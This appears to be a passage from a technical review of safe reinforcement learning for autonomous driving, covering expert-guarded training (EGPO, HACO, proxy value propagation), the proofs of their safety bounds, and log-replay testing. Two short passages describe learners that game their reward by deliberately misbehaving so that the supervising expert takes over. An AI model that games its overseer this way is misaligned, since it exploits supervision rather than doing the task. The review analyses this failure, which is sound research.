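The reward in these experiments is progress along the route plus 20 points for reaching the destination. The learner receives it no matter who is driving, so a learner that gets the expert to drive the whole way collects about as much reward as the expert would. It can easily do this by trying to steer off the road. A good expert gives such an action almost no probability, so the switch rejects it and the expert drives on towards the destination.

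Peng and colleagues trained a learner without any penalty for interventions. The expert had to take over extremely often, and the learner ended up driving straight towards the edge of the road. In tests without the expert, it left the road every time and never reached its destination. The same danger exists with any safety layer that replaces bad proposals with good actions.

EGPO therefore counts each intervention as a cost of 1 and solves a constrained problem:

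maximise expected total reward subject to expected interventions per drive ≤ *C*

The experiments used *C* = 20 and drives of up to 1,500 steps, so the expert could act in about 1.3% of the steps of a full-length drive. A second critic estimates how many interventions will follow each action. The policy learns to maximise the reward estimate minus λ times the intervention estimate, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight from constrained reinforcement learning.

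This objective has no separate penalty for collisions. If the switch accepts an action that causes a crash, the learner loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned.

### Keeping the price from swinging

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual update of λ is integral control, because λ is a running total of past excesses. Suppose that interventions start far above the limit and gradually fall. λ keeps rising until they reach the limit, so it is highest just when interventions no longer need to fall. Interventions then drop well below the limit, λ takes many rounds to come down, and by the time it does, interventions are rising again.

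They replaced the running total with a *PID controller*, one of the most widely used designs in control engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each round of training,

λ = max(0, *K*_P · Δ + *K*_I · *I* + *K*_D · *D*)

where Δ is the current excess over the limit, *I* is the running total of Δ (never less than zero), and *D* is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional part responds to an excess at once and disappears along with it. The derivative part raises the price while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. The integral part removes a small but persistent excess, which the other two would tolerate.

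EGPO used *K*_P = 5, *K*_I = 0.01 and *K*_D = 0.1. If interventions have just risen from 25 to 30 per drive, against a limit of 20, and the running total of the excess is 400, then λ = 5 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5. If interventions fall to 20 in the next round, λ drops to 4, whereas a purely integral controller would leave λ unchanged.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots try to reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, the amount of contact with hazards oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional part damped most of the oscillations and allowed high rewards with fewer violations. Speeding up the ordinary multiplier's updates also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

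Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the highest-cost 1% of runs were worse with PID. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the three *K* values, and that good values rarely carry over to another task. Its proposed controller, which also estimates the disturbances caused by the changing policy, reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on benchmark tasks. *LOCU* (2026), which deals with several constraints at once, also lists the multiplier's sensitivity as an open problem. Researchers still use PID-controlled multipliers as a baseline for driving, for example in the MetaDrive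 experiments of *SAFER* (2026).

### What the theorem bounds

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the car fails during training. They assume that in every state, the expert's probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most ε. Let *V* be the expected discounted number of failures, in which a failure after *t* steps counts as γ^*t*. The theorem is

*V* ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γ*K*/(1 − γ))

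where *K* is the largest area that the accepted actions cover in any state.

The proof compares the guarded learner with the expert driving alone. The expert fails with probability at most ε at each step, which adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ) over a discounted drive and explains the 1 in the brackets. Steps where the switch hands control to the expert add no extra risk, so any extra risk must come from the learner's accepted actions.

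An accepted action may itself be unsafe. The expert gives every accepted action a density of at least η, so if the unsafe ones covered an area larger than ε/η, the expert would choose them with a probability greater than ε, which contradicts the assumption. This produces the 1/η. An accepted action may also be harmless in itself but lead to a state in which the expert is more likely to fail later. From any state, the expert's discounted failures total at most ε/(1 − γ), and this produces the part with *K*.

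For a worked example, take γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05. If steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, all possible actions together cover an area of 4, so *K* can't be larger than 4. The bracket is then 1 + 20 + 99 × 4 = 417, and the bound is 41,700 times ε:

| Expert's error per step (ε) | Bound on discounted failures |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.04 |

With γ = 0.99, the discounted count mostly reflects the next hundred steps or so, which is about 20 seconds because a step in the experiments lasts about 0.2 seconds. For an expert that makes at most one error in 10,000 steps, the bound guarantees no more than about four failures in that time, which is too weak to be useful. The term with *K* contributes most of the bound. As Xue and colleagues note, the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so looking further ahead quickly weakens the guarantee.

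An error rate of one in a million gives a more meaningful bound but is hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, a test would need three million steps without an error, or about 165 hours of driving. Even then, it would support this rate only as an average over the situations tested, whereas the theorem requires it in every state.

The expert in the experiments was much worse than this. It collided 1.26 times per test drive, and a drive lasted at most 1,500 steps, so its average error rate was at least 0.00084 per step. If it was no better in the training scenes, the bound is at least 35, compared with 100 for a car that failed at every step. Peng and colleagues observed almost no collisions during training, but the theorem does little to explain this result.

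The theorem also bounds only the failures of the learner and the expert guardian together. It gives no limit for the trained policy driving alone, which is how the policy was tested and would normally be used. Keeping the expert after training would preserve the bound, but the expert could then drive the car itself.

### A gap in the proof

One step in the paper's appendix is valid for discrete actions but not for continuous ones such as steering and acceleration. The chance that the learner takes an unsafe accepted action is the integral of the learner's density over all such actions. The proof replaces this integral with the area those actions cover, which is an upper limit only if the density never exceeds 1. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, a learner that spreads its choices evenly over a tenth of the steering range and a tenth of the acceleration range has a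 density of 25 there.

With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.05, unsafe accepted actions can cover an area of 0.002. If the learner always picks its action from that area, the switch accepts every choice and the car fails at every step. The discounted count is then 100 instead of the 4.2 that the theorem allows. Ordinary training may never produce such a learner, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any learner.

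The proof can be repaired if the learner's density has a known maximum *M*, which a designer could enforce by requiring some randomness in its actions. The 1/η then becomes *M*/η. The proof is also looser than necessary in another place: *K* can be replaced by 1, because the learner's probability of choosing an accepted action is at most 1. The corrected bound is

*V* ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + *M*/η + γ/(1 − γ))

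For *M* = 25, this comes to 60,000 times ε, or 6 failures for ε = 0.0001 and 0.06 for ε = 0.000001. These numbers are similar to the original ones, but a learner that is allowed to become nearly deterministic has no useful bound. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, repeats the faulty step in its proof.

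### Results on unseen roads

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, on randomly generated roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The policy received the car's own motion, directions to the destination and 240 distance measurements reaching up to 50 metres. It trained in 100 scenes for about 200,000 steps, equal to 11 hours of driving, and then drove without the guardian in 50 other scenes. Each collision with a vehicle or obstacle added 1 to the cost. All experiments used five random seeds.

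The comparison included several methods that learn in other ways from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving. *Behaviour cloning* copies the expert's recorded actions. *DAgger* also lets the learner drive part of the time and collects the expert's actions in the resulting situations.

| Method | Reached destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| *Other methods that learn from the expert* | | |
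| Conservative Q-learning | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| GAIL | 60% | 0.68 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| *Methods without an expert* | | |
| SAC with a collision penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 43% | 1.03 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 41% | 3.93 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 21% | 1.71 |

EGPO matched the expert's success rate with less than half the expert's cost. No other method came within ten percentage points of that success rate. But EGPO's cost of 0.56 still means more than one collision for every two drives, so its policy is safe only in comparison with the others.

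Behaviour cloning had the lowest cost, but it drove at an average of 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO, and often failed to reach its destination. A car that drives slowly and doesn't finish its route has fewer chances to hit something, and the cost per drive doesn't correct for distance.

Every policy that learned from the expert had a lower cost than the expert itself, including those that learned from recordings with no guardian involved. The takeovers alone therefore can't explain EGPO's advantage over its expert. Peng and colleagues explain the lower cost only for behaviour cloning, where they attribute it to low speed.

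The test scenes were new to the policy, but they came from the same generator as the training scenes, with the same kinds of road, obstacle and simulated driver. The result shows that the policy did not just memorise 100 routes, but it is weaker evidence of how the policy would perform in traffic that behaves differently.

### What each part contributed

Peng and colleagues also trained versions of EGPO with one part removed or replaced:

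| Version | Reached destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Without the conservative Q-learning term | 80% | 0.43 |
| Without any reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiplier instead of PID | 67% | 0.59 |
| Switch based on distance rules | 57% | 0.91 |
| Without the intervention penalty | 0% | 1.00 |

The intervention penalty is essential, and how the algorithm sets the penalty's weight also matters. Replacing the PID controller with the ordinary update reduced the success rate by 18 points. *Saute RL* found a much smaller effect, possibly because the algorithms differ. Peng and colleagues report that the ordinary update was highly unstable with SAC, whereas *Saute RL* made its comparison using a method that keeps each policy update small.

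The evidence that the conservative Q-learning term helps is weak. Removing it lowered the success rate by five points, which is no more than the variation between seeds, and the average cost fell rather than rose. Peng and colleagues also found training less stable without the term, which may be the better reason to keep it.

The most informative result came from the version without any reward, in which the learner's only feedback was the expert's interventions. The learner still reached its destination in 79% of drives, more than any of the imitation methods. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues removed both the reward and the probability-based switch, calling them "redundant designs".

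This also suggests why the rule-based switch did badly. It called in the expert when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. But a distance rule also gives the learner much less information, because it reacts only to near-misses, while the probability-based switch reacts to anything the expert would be unlikely to do, such as stopping for no reason. Much of EGPO's success may therefore come from detailed imitation of the expert rather than from recognising danger.

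Raising the threshold η makes the theorem's bound smaller, because the switch accepts fewer actions. In the experiments, however, the learner performed worse as η rose above 0.05, since it had less freedom to explore. If η is so high that the expert does all the driving, λ becomes very large, which damages training. With η = 0, the switch accepts every action and EGPO becomes plain SAC.

### Weaker and less random experts

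Peng and colleagues repeated the training with two earlier versions of the expert, which had reached their destination in only 60% and 30% of test drives. Training with these experts involved more collisions, as the theorem would suggest, and the resulting policies earned less reward. The researchers suspect that an immature expert intervenes too erratically for the learner to learn which of its actions were mistakes.

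Xue and colleagues, who include three of EGPO's four original authors, later tested EGPO again with strong, medium and weak experts. They used the same numbers of training and test scenes and four random seeds. With the medium and weak experts, the expert's performance clearly limited the learner's. The expert also kept intervening often, whereas in the original study takeovers declined as the learner improved.

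EGPO did especially badly with an expert trained by SAC, although the other method in the rerun coped well with it. Xue and colleagues attribute EGPO's poor result to this expert being less random than the usual one. As in the steering example, a less random expert accepts a narrower range of actions, so it takes over more often and the learner gets less practice in the situations it will face alone. Such an expert may drive very well, but the switch treats even small, harmless differences from its choice as errors. The same group's newer method avoids the problem by comparing the expected future rewards of the two actions instead of their probabilities.

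### The cost of the expert

The comparison with methods that have no expert is less fair than it looks, because EGPO's 200,000 steps don't include the expert's training. The expert was a PPO policy with a Lagrange multiplier, trained for a long time on batches of 160,000 steps, so two batches contained more driving than the learner's entire training. Peng and colleagues also tuned the expert's reward for safety by doubling the penalty for collisions and adding further penalties for dangerous actions. By contrast, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier reached its 65% success rate after training from scratch for 11 simulated hours.

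Longer training closes part of the gap. Li and colleagues trained the methods without an expert for a million steps in MetaDrive. SAC with a collision penalty then reached its destination in 82% of drives, with a safety cost of 0.73, and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier did so in 73%, with a safety cost of 0.72. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the study used a different reward and only 50 training scenes. Its results for Constrained Policy Optimization are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so they probably don't come from a new run. In another study, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), plain SAC had a success rate of 73% and a safety cost of 1.00 after a million steps.

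A learner without an expert can eventually perform fairly close to EGPO, but it crashes far more during training. Li and colleagues counted about 2,800 safety violations while training SAC with a collision penalty, and 1,800 with a Lagrange multiplier. Training the expert must have involved many crashes as well, though the EGPO paper doesn't include a count. Ordinary PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had about 11,600 violations in the later study's million steps.

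EGPO therefore moves most of the crashes to an earlier stage instead of avoiding them. This would be valuable if the expert could learn in a simulator and then protect a learner on real roads. But the expert would have to be as safe on those roads as in the simulator, and none of these experiments tests that.

Experts trained by reinforcement learning have improved since 2021. *PlanRL* (2026) presents one that outperforms a strong rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator by 8 to 21 points on the benchmark's driving score. Such experts can still make basic errors. When the researchers added a simple emergency-braking rule to Roach, an earlier learned expert, its performance improved substantially, and on one benchmark its success rate then exceeded the new expert's. The same rule helped the new expert only a little, partly because it made the car too cautious. If a braking rule can prevent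 so many of an expert's failures, the expert's error rate is probably far above the one in a million that would make the theorem useful.

### A person as the guardian

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial in which the expert was a human driver, who needs no simulator training. The person watched the learner drive on a single map and took over with a paddle on the steering wheel whenever it seemed necessary. After 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, the policy reached its destination in 90% of test drives. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier reached 94% but needed 185,000 steps. Behaviour cloning, trained on 15,000 steps of the person's own driving, failed in every test drive.

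The total cost during training was about 6 with the human guardian and 452 for SAC with the multiplier. Much of this difference comes from the shorter training with the guardian. Per 1,000 steps, the costs were 0.4 and 2.4, so the guardian reduced the collision rate to about a sixth. Despite the safer training, the final policy trained with the guardian was less safe, with a cost of 0.12 per test drive compared with 0.06 for SAC with the multiplier.

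Training and testing took place on the same map, so the trial doesn't show how the policy would perform on unfamiliar roads. The theorem doesn't apply to the trial either, because a person can't supply the exact probability of each action that the switch compares with η, and may notice the danger too late.

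## Experiments with human and imperfect experts

Human drivers can't supervise a learner for days as a neural network can, so researchers looked early for ways to call on them less often. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger in which a second network decides when to hand control to a reference driver. The learner drove from camera images in TORCS, a racing simulator. The second network predicted whether the learner's steering would differ from the reference driver's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the reference driver took over, and only those moments went into the new training data.

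After three rounds, the learner completed all its laps on three unfamiliar tracks. Even a plain imitator completed them if it could hand control to the reference driver. In that case, the reference driver drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

The comparison ignores braking, so a learner that steers correctly but fails to brake for a stationary car can count as safe. If the second network misses a dangerous moment, that moment stays out of the new training data, so later rounds do little to correct the mistake. The reference driver was a program that had the exact positions of nearby cars and could take over instantly.

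### What changes with a human guardian

EGPO's switch checks action probabilities, which a human guardian doesn't provide, so the human has to decide when to intervene, usually by pressing a button or paddle. People react late, so the learner may already be correcting its mistake when they intervene, and a good action is then labelled as bad in the training data.

DAgger is also awkward for people because they have to give the right action while the learner drives. Zhang and Cho note that people choose worse actions when they can't feel the effect of their own controls.

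Human time is also scarce. In the two main simulator studies with people, sessions lasted about an hour at most and were followed by at least three hours' rest. An hour at ten steps a second yields 36,000 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning in the same studies used a million.

### Learning from interventions without a reward

Li and colleagues designed Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) around these limits. A person watches the learner drive in MetaDrive and takes over with a steering wheel and pedals when necessary. The learner receives only its own actions, the person's actions and a record of when the person intervened, with no reward or record of collisions.

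HACO trains two critics. The first estimates a *proxy value* *Q*, which stands in for the missing reward. Whenever the person overrides the learner, training raises the value of the human's action relative to the rejected one, as EGPO's conservative Q-learning term does. Training also moves the value of every action the car carried out towards

γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

plus a small bonus for varied behaviour. This is the usual critic target with the reward left out. It spreads values backwards in time, so the learner can also value actions in places where the person never took over.

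The second critic estimates the cost of future interventions. HACO charges this cost only at the first step of each intervention:

*C* = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two actions, drawn as arrows with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. If the learner accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0, so a late intervention does not penalise a learner that is already braking. But the angle doesn't depend on the arrows' length, so the cost is also 0 when the learner brakes gently and the person brakes hard. Only the first critic accounts for that difference.

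The policy learns to maximise the proxy value minus the intervention cost, again with a bonus for variety. Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost of 1 per intervention instead, and the resulting policy never left its starting point in tests. They attribute this to mistimed interventions. Without any intervention cost, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road, as EGPO's learner had. They ran each of these variants only once.

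In the main experiment, run three times, the human driver was in control for about 8,300 of 30,000 steps, in a session of roughly 50 minutes. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of test drives on unseen roads, with 0.79 collisions per drive. The human driver reached the destination in 98% of drives, with 0.16 collisions per drive.

Training involved about 30 collisions, compared with nearly 2,800 for SAC with a collision penalty. As in EGPO's human trial, much of the difference comes from shorter training. The collision rates were 1.0 and 2.8 per 1,000 steps, respectively.

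When the person intervened less often but for longer, success fell to 40%, again in a single run. People usually rescue a car by slowing down, and Li and colleagues report that the learner became slow and gave way too often at junctions. They also trained HACO for 8,000 steps in one CARLA town and tested it in another, where it reached its destination in 35% of drives. PPO had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, but with far more safety violations.

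### Proxy value propagation and the effect of fatigue

HACO's first critic can keep increasing the difference between the values it assigns to the human's action and the rejected one without limit. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fixed targets of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one. The values still spread to other steps as in HACO, but the method has no second critic.

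A seemingly simpler reward of +1 for human actions failed in a preliminary experiment. The car never carries out the rejected action, so there is no next state from which to calculate that action's value. Only takeovers then earn a reward, so the learner misbehaves to trigger them.

Other changes deal with the limits of human supervision. Interventions become rare as the learner improves, so half of each training batch comes from steps in which the person drove. The policy is also deterministic, because participants found the jittery driving of a random policy exhausting. In CARLA, when Peng and colleagues made the policy random again, the success rate fell from 73% to 20%, and the person had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600.

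Five students aged 20 to 30 took part in the study, all with driving licences and video game experience. In a survey about stress, where 5 meant most relaxed, they gave the new method 4.7 and HACO 2.3. The table compares results on unseen MetaDrive roads.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Collisions in training | Reached destination | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
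| HACO, original study | 8,300 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| HACO, rerun | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| SAC with a collision penalty | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

Part of HACO's drop to 14% in the rerun could be due to the switch from a steering wheel to a keyboard, the different supervisors, or chance variation, which can't be judged because the table gives no spread for the rerun. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable when only a handful of people took part in the tests.

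Proxy value propagation had a slightly higher success rate than the original HACO, but it didn't drive more safely. Even the best version saved during training had a collision rate more than twice the 0.39 of the human demonstrations in the same study.

### Seven minutes with a physical robot

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved the method from the simulator to physical robots. They added a training term that makes the policy copy the person's actions directly, and trained a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

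The delivery robot learned to drive along a 20-metre corridor using colour and depth images. The comparison method, behaviour cloning, learned from about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, and a trial counted as a failure if the robot got stuck or hit something.

| Corridor task | Behaviour cloning | Learning from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
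| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, both robots followed a person around an empty car park. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including 20 with sharp turns that never occurred in training. Behaviour cloning failed all 20. Peng and colleagues explain that the person usually stays in view in demonstrations, so the cloned policy never learns what to do after losing sight of them.

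These are the strongest results for human interventions so far, because real cameras and control delays are hard to simulate, but they are modest evidence of safety. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the delivery robot failed to get past fixed obstacles in three of 20 attempts. Unlike a car, a small robot at walking pace can also stop almost immediately.

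### Unusual actions that are safe

All these methods treat a disagreement with the expert as a mistake by the learner. A person can in principle tolerate an unusual manoeuvre, but participants in the proxy value study were told to intervene against danger, traffic violations and anything they would have done differently. The learner can't distinguish between these reasons for intervening. In one HACO example, the car could pass another vehicle on either side, but the critic assigned a much higher value to the right side, matching the human preference for passing on that side.

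Xue and colleagues replaced the test for agreement with a test of consequences. Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, intervenes only if

*V*(*s*) − average *Q*(*s*, learner's action) > *m*

*V* is the total reward expected if the expert drives from here on. *Q* is the total expected if the learner takes one action and the expert drives afterwards. The designer sets the tolerance *m*. Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and *V* is 50. If *Q* for pulling out to overtake is 54, the learner may continue, even if the expert would never overtake. If another car is close behind in the next lane and *Q* for pulling out is 35, the expert takes over for any *m* below 15.

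They prove that the learner and expert together earn at least

*R*(expert) − (1 − β) · *m*/(1 − γ)

where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the expert intervenes. At γ = 0.99 and *m* = 0.1, the pair can fall at most 10 points behind the expert. The corresponding term for EGPO-style switches grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), and those switches also have an upper limit tied to the expert's own performance. The new rule has no such upper limit.

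The safety bound is weaker. If each unit of safety cost subtracts *w* points from the reward, the pair's expected cost is at most

*K*(expert) + (1 − β) · *m*/(*w*(1 − γ)) + (*R*(pair) − *R*(expert))/*w*

The last term grows when the pair outperforms the expert. If the penalty for a crash is 5 points and the pair scores 20 points more by driving faster, the bound allows four more crashes. The same trade-off between speed and safety makes collision penalties unreliable in ordinary reinforcement learning.

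Both bounds also assume that the true values of *V* and *Q* are known. In practice, a group of networks estimates them from the expert's drives, and the expert also takes over when the estimates differ widely. An unusual action is therefore allowed only if the networks give similar estimates of its consequences. This check is sensible, but its reliability depends on how well the expert's drives cover the situation.

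In MetaDrive, learners trained this way outperformed their medium and weak experts on unseen roads and had lower safety costs in training than EGPO. Interventions also fell quickly. All the experts were programs. A human expert would have to drive enough to provide data for training the value networks. The method also needs a reward, which HACO did not.

### Letting the learner ask for help

A guardian who decides when to intervene must watch constantly. Several methods let the learner ask for help instead, usually when an ensemble of policies disagrees. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how this can fail. In one MetaDrive scene, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert judged an intervention necessary, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In another, the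 ensemble asked for help on a curve that the learner could already handle.

The method trains a critic to predict interventions. The critic's target is +1 for a learner's action that differs substantially from the expert's and −1 for the expert's own action. These values spread to earlier steps, so the learner can ask for help in advance. It asks when the critic's score reaches the top 5% of scores on the learner's past states.

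With 2,000 steps of expert time, this policy reached its destination in 82% of test drives, almost as often as the expert (84%). Four earlier interactive methods did so in 58% to 62%. Some of them, including proxy value propagation, needed an expert to watch every step, so their training ended after 2,000 steps. The new method trained for 7,700 steps, about 5,800 of them with nobody watching. That saves effort in a simulator, but on a real road it would remove the protection a guardian provides during training. The experts were again neural networks, which Cai and colleagues assume always behave correctly.

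Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, also regulate how long the expert's help lasts. Their learner controls a car's speed at CARLA junctions without traffic lights, using a camera and laser scans. Several network heads each predict a range of total rewards for every action. The learner requests advice when the heads' predictions differ too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when the worst predicted outcomes of its chosen action vary too much, which suggests a risky one. The threshold for each measure is a chosen percentile of its recent values.

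The expert then drives for several steps, and afterwards the learner must drive alone for a while. Expert actions earn the ordinary reward, so the learner can still discover that its own action was better. The table shows success rates at three unseen junctions and two traffic densities. Unless stated otherwise, advice was available for half the training steps.

| Training version | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
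|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step of advice, 1 alone | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 alone | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 steps of advice, 20 alone | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| 20 steps of advice, 10 alone | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| 5 and 5, advice for 25% of training | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 and 5, advice for 75% of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| The same 75%, with early return of control | 72.1% | 59.3% |
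| 5 and 5, with a stop rule in tests | 76.1% | 67.2% |

Single steps of advice didn't help, probably because the learner never saw a complete manoeuvre. Too much advice made the policy perform worse than no advice, especially in dense traffic, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. Returning control early, once the learner's own action looked better than the expert's, recovered most of the lost performance.

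The best training version gained five to seven percentage points over no advice. This improvement is plausible but uncertain, because each version had three training runs, with spreads of roughly three to seven points. The failure rate counts collisions, leaving the road and running out of time together, so it doesn't show how many crashes the advice prevented.

The stop rule works without an expert. It stops the car when the risk estimate exceeds its 90th percentile on a validation set. It helped more in dense traffic, but a third of those drives still failed. A policy that is confidently wrong will not trigger the rule, and stopping in the middle of a junction can be dangerous.

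### Hazards that the expert misses

The absence of an intervention is weaker evidence of safety than an intervention is of danger. Peng and colleagues treat a lack of intervention as a sign that the learner's behaviour matches human preferences. But if the expert overlooks a cyclist and the car hits the cyclist, a method without rewards or collision costs has no signal that anything went wrong, and the critic may give high values to the actions that led to the collision.

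They also tried adding the simulator's reward, which includes a collision penalty. Collisions fell from 77 to 30 in training and from 0.90 to 0.77 per drive in tests, but the success rate also fell, from 86% to 76%. A single run is weak evidence, but the drop in collisions is consistent with the penalty covering some dangers that people miss.

Their theorem includes these misses explicitly. The expected discounted number of actions that go against the person's intentions during training is at most

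(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

where κ is the chance per step that the learner does something undesired and the person fails to intervene, ε is the person's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps in which the person drives. If κ and ε are both 0.001, ψ is 0.37 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.137, and misses account for nearly three quarters of it. The product εψ also requires that people make no more errors during takeovers than ε allows, though takeovers are often the hardest moments.

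Nobody measured κ, but the experiment gives a rough idea of the total. There were 77 collisions in 40,000 steps, or about 0.002 per step. If every collision counts as undesired, the bound for that training can't be much below 0.2 over a horizon of about ten seconds.

The HACO paper has a similar theorem, but its last line squares the human error rate in a term where the derivation contains it only once, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, no missed hazards and the largest possible range of accepted actions, the printed bound is 0.14, but the corrected bound is about 40, too large to be a useful guarantee.

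Programs used as experts pose a different problem because they can act on information the learner lacks. CARLA's built-in driver, the expert in the 2026 study, has the position of every vehicle, including those hidden from the learner's sensors. It can safely enter a junction after checking these positions for approaching cars. A learner that copies this action when its view is blocked risks a collision, even though it agrees with the expert. Having the learner ask for advice when the risk is high doesn't solve this, because the advice may depend on the same hidden information.

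Even the measurement of safety can depend on the expert. The 2025 study of learners that ask for help defines a safety-critical state as one in which the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply, so its measure can't detect a hazard that the expert doesn't react to.

A more direct remedy is to help people notice danger sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displays the path the car would follow if the learner repeated its current action, so that the person can intervene before the situation becomes critical. Training also applies each correction to several predicted states along that path, making the human's action more probable there than the learner's. The learner therefore gets examples of dangerous states without the car having to enter them.

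A correction may not suit the later states it is extended to. Steering left may be correct ten metres before a traffic cone but wrong once the car is beside it. Extending a correction further covers more dangerous states but makes such wrong labels more likely. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the learner's performance and the human's that includes the error from these labels. Because the bound compares the learner with the human, it does not cover hazards that the human overlooks even on the displayed path.

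## Tests on replays of recorded traffic

Simulated drivers behave as programmed, so a policy that drives well among them may not be ready for real traffic. *Log replay* tests the policy in recordings of real traffic. Researchers take a scene recorded by a drone or a car with sensors, remove one vehicle and let the policy drive in its place. All other road users repeat their recorded motion, whatever the policy does.

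### What a recording adds

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of manual driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The recordings contain things that a simulator's designer might never think of, such as double parking in Boston, Pittsburgh's customs about who goes first at a left turn, and crowds at casino pick-up points in Las Vegas. They contain no night driving or heavy rain, because the labeling software works less well in those conditions.

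As in the Aachen junction study, a recording also shows that the task can be done in the time available, because a person has already done it.

Replay also gives every policy exactly the same traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with road users that react but tests with replay for this reason. If the other cars react, a bad result may come from the model that drives them rather than from the policy being tested. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists realism, repeatability and efficiency as the advantages of replay, and the other vehicles' failure to react as its limitation.

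### Crashes that the replay causes

Suppose a person was recorded driving at 30 m/s with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the replay, a policy takes this person's place and drives at 27 m/s. A real driver behind it would slow down, but the replayed car closes the gap at 3 m/s and hits the policy's car after about seven seconds.

Researchers usually exclude such crashes with a rule about who is at fault. In nuPlan's scoring, a policy is at fault if it hits a stationary road user or one in front of it, or if it collides with a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stopped.

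In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving policies through reconstructions of recorded scenes, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Each version had 656 runs. With replay, 195 runs included a crash that was not the policy's fault, compared with nine when the other vehicles could brake. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the policy, so excluding these crashes seems mostly right.

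Crashes that were the policy's fault rose from 113 to 139 when the traffic reacted, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's abstract presents it as evidence that tests on replayed traffic miss some of a policy's own mistakes.

The blame rule still doesn't count a collision against a policy that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is, and no such rule corrects for this. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed driver also slows down for the policy, even if the policy arrives later or merges more abruptly.

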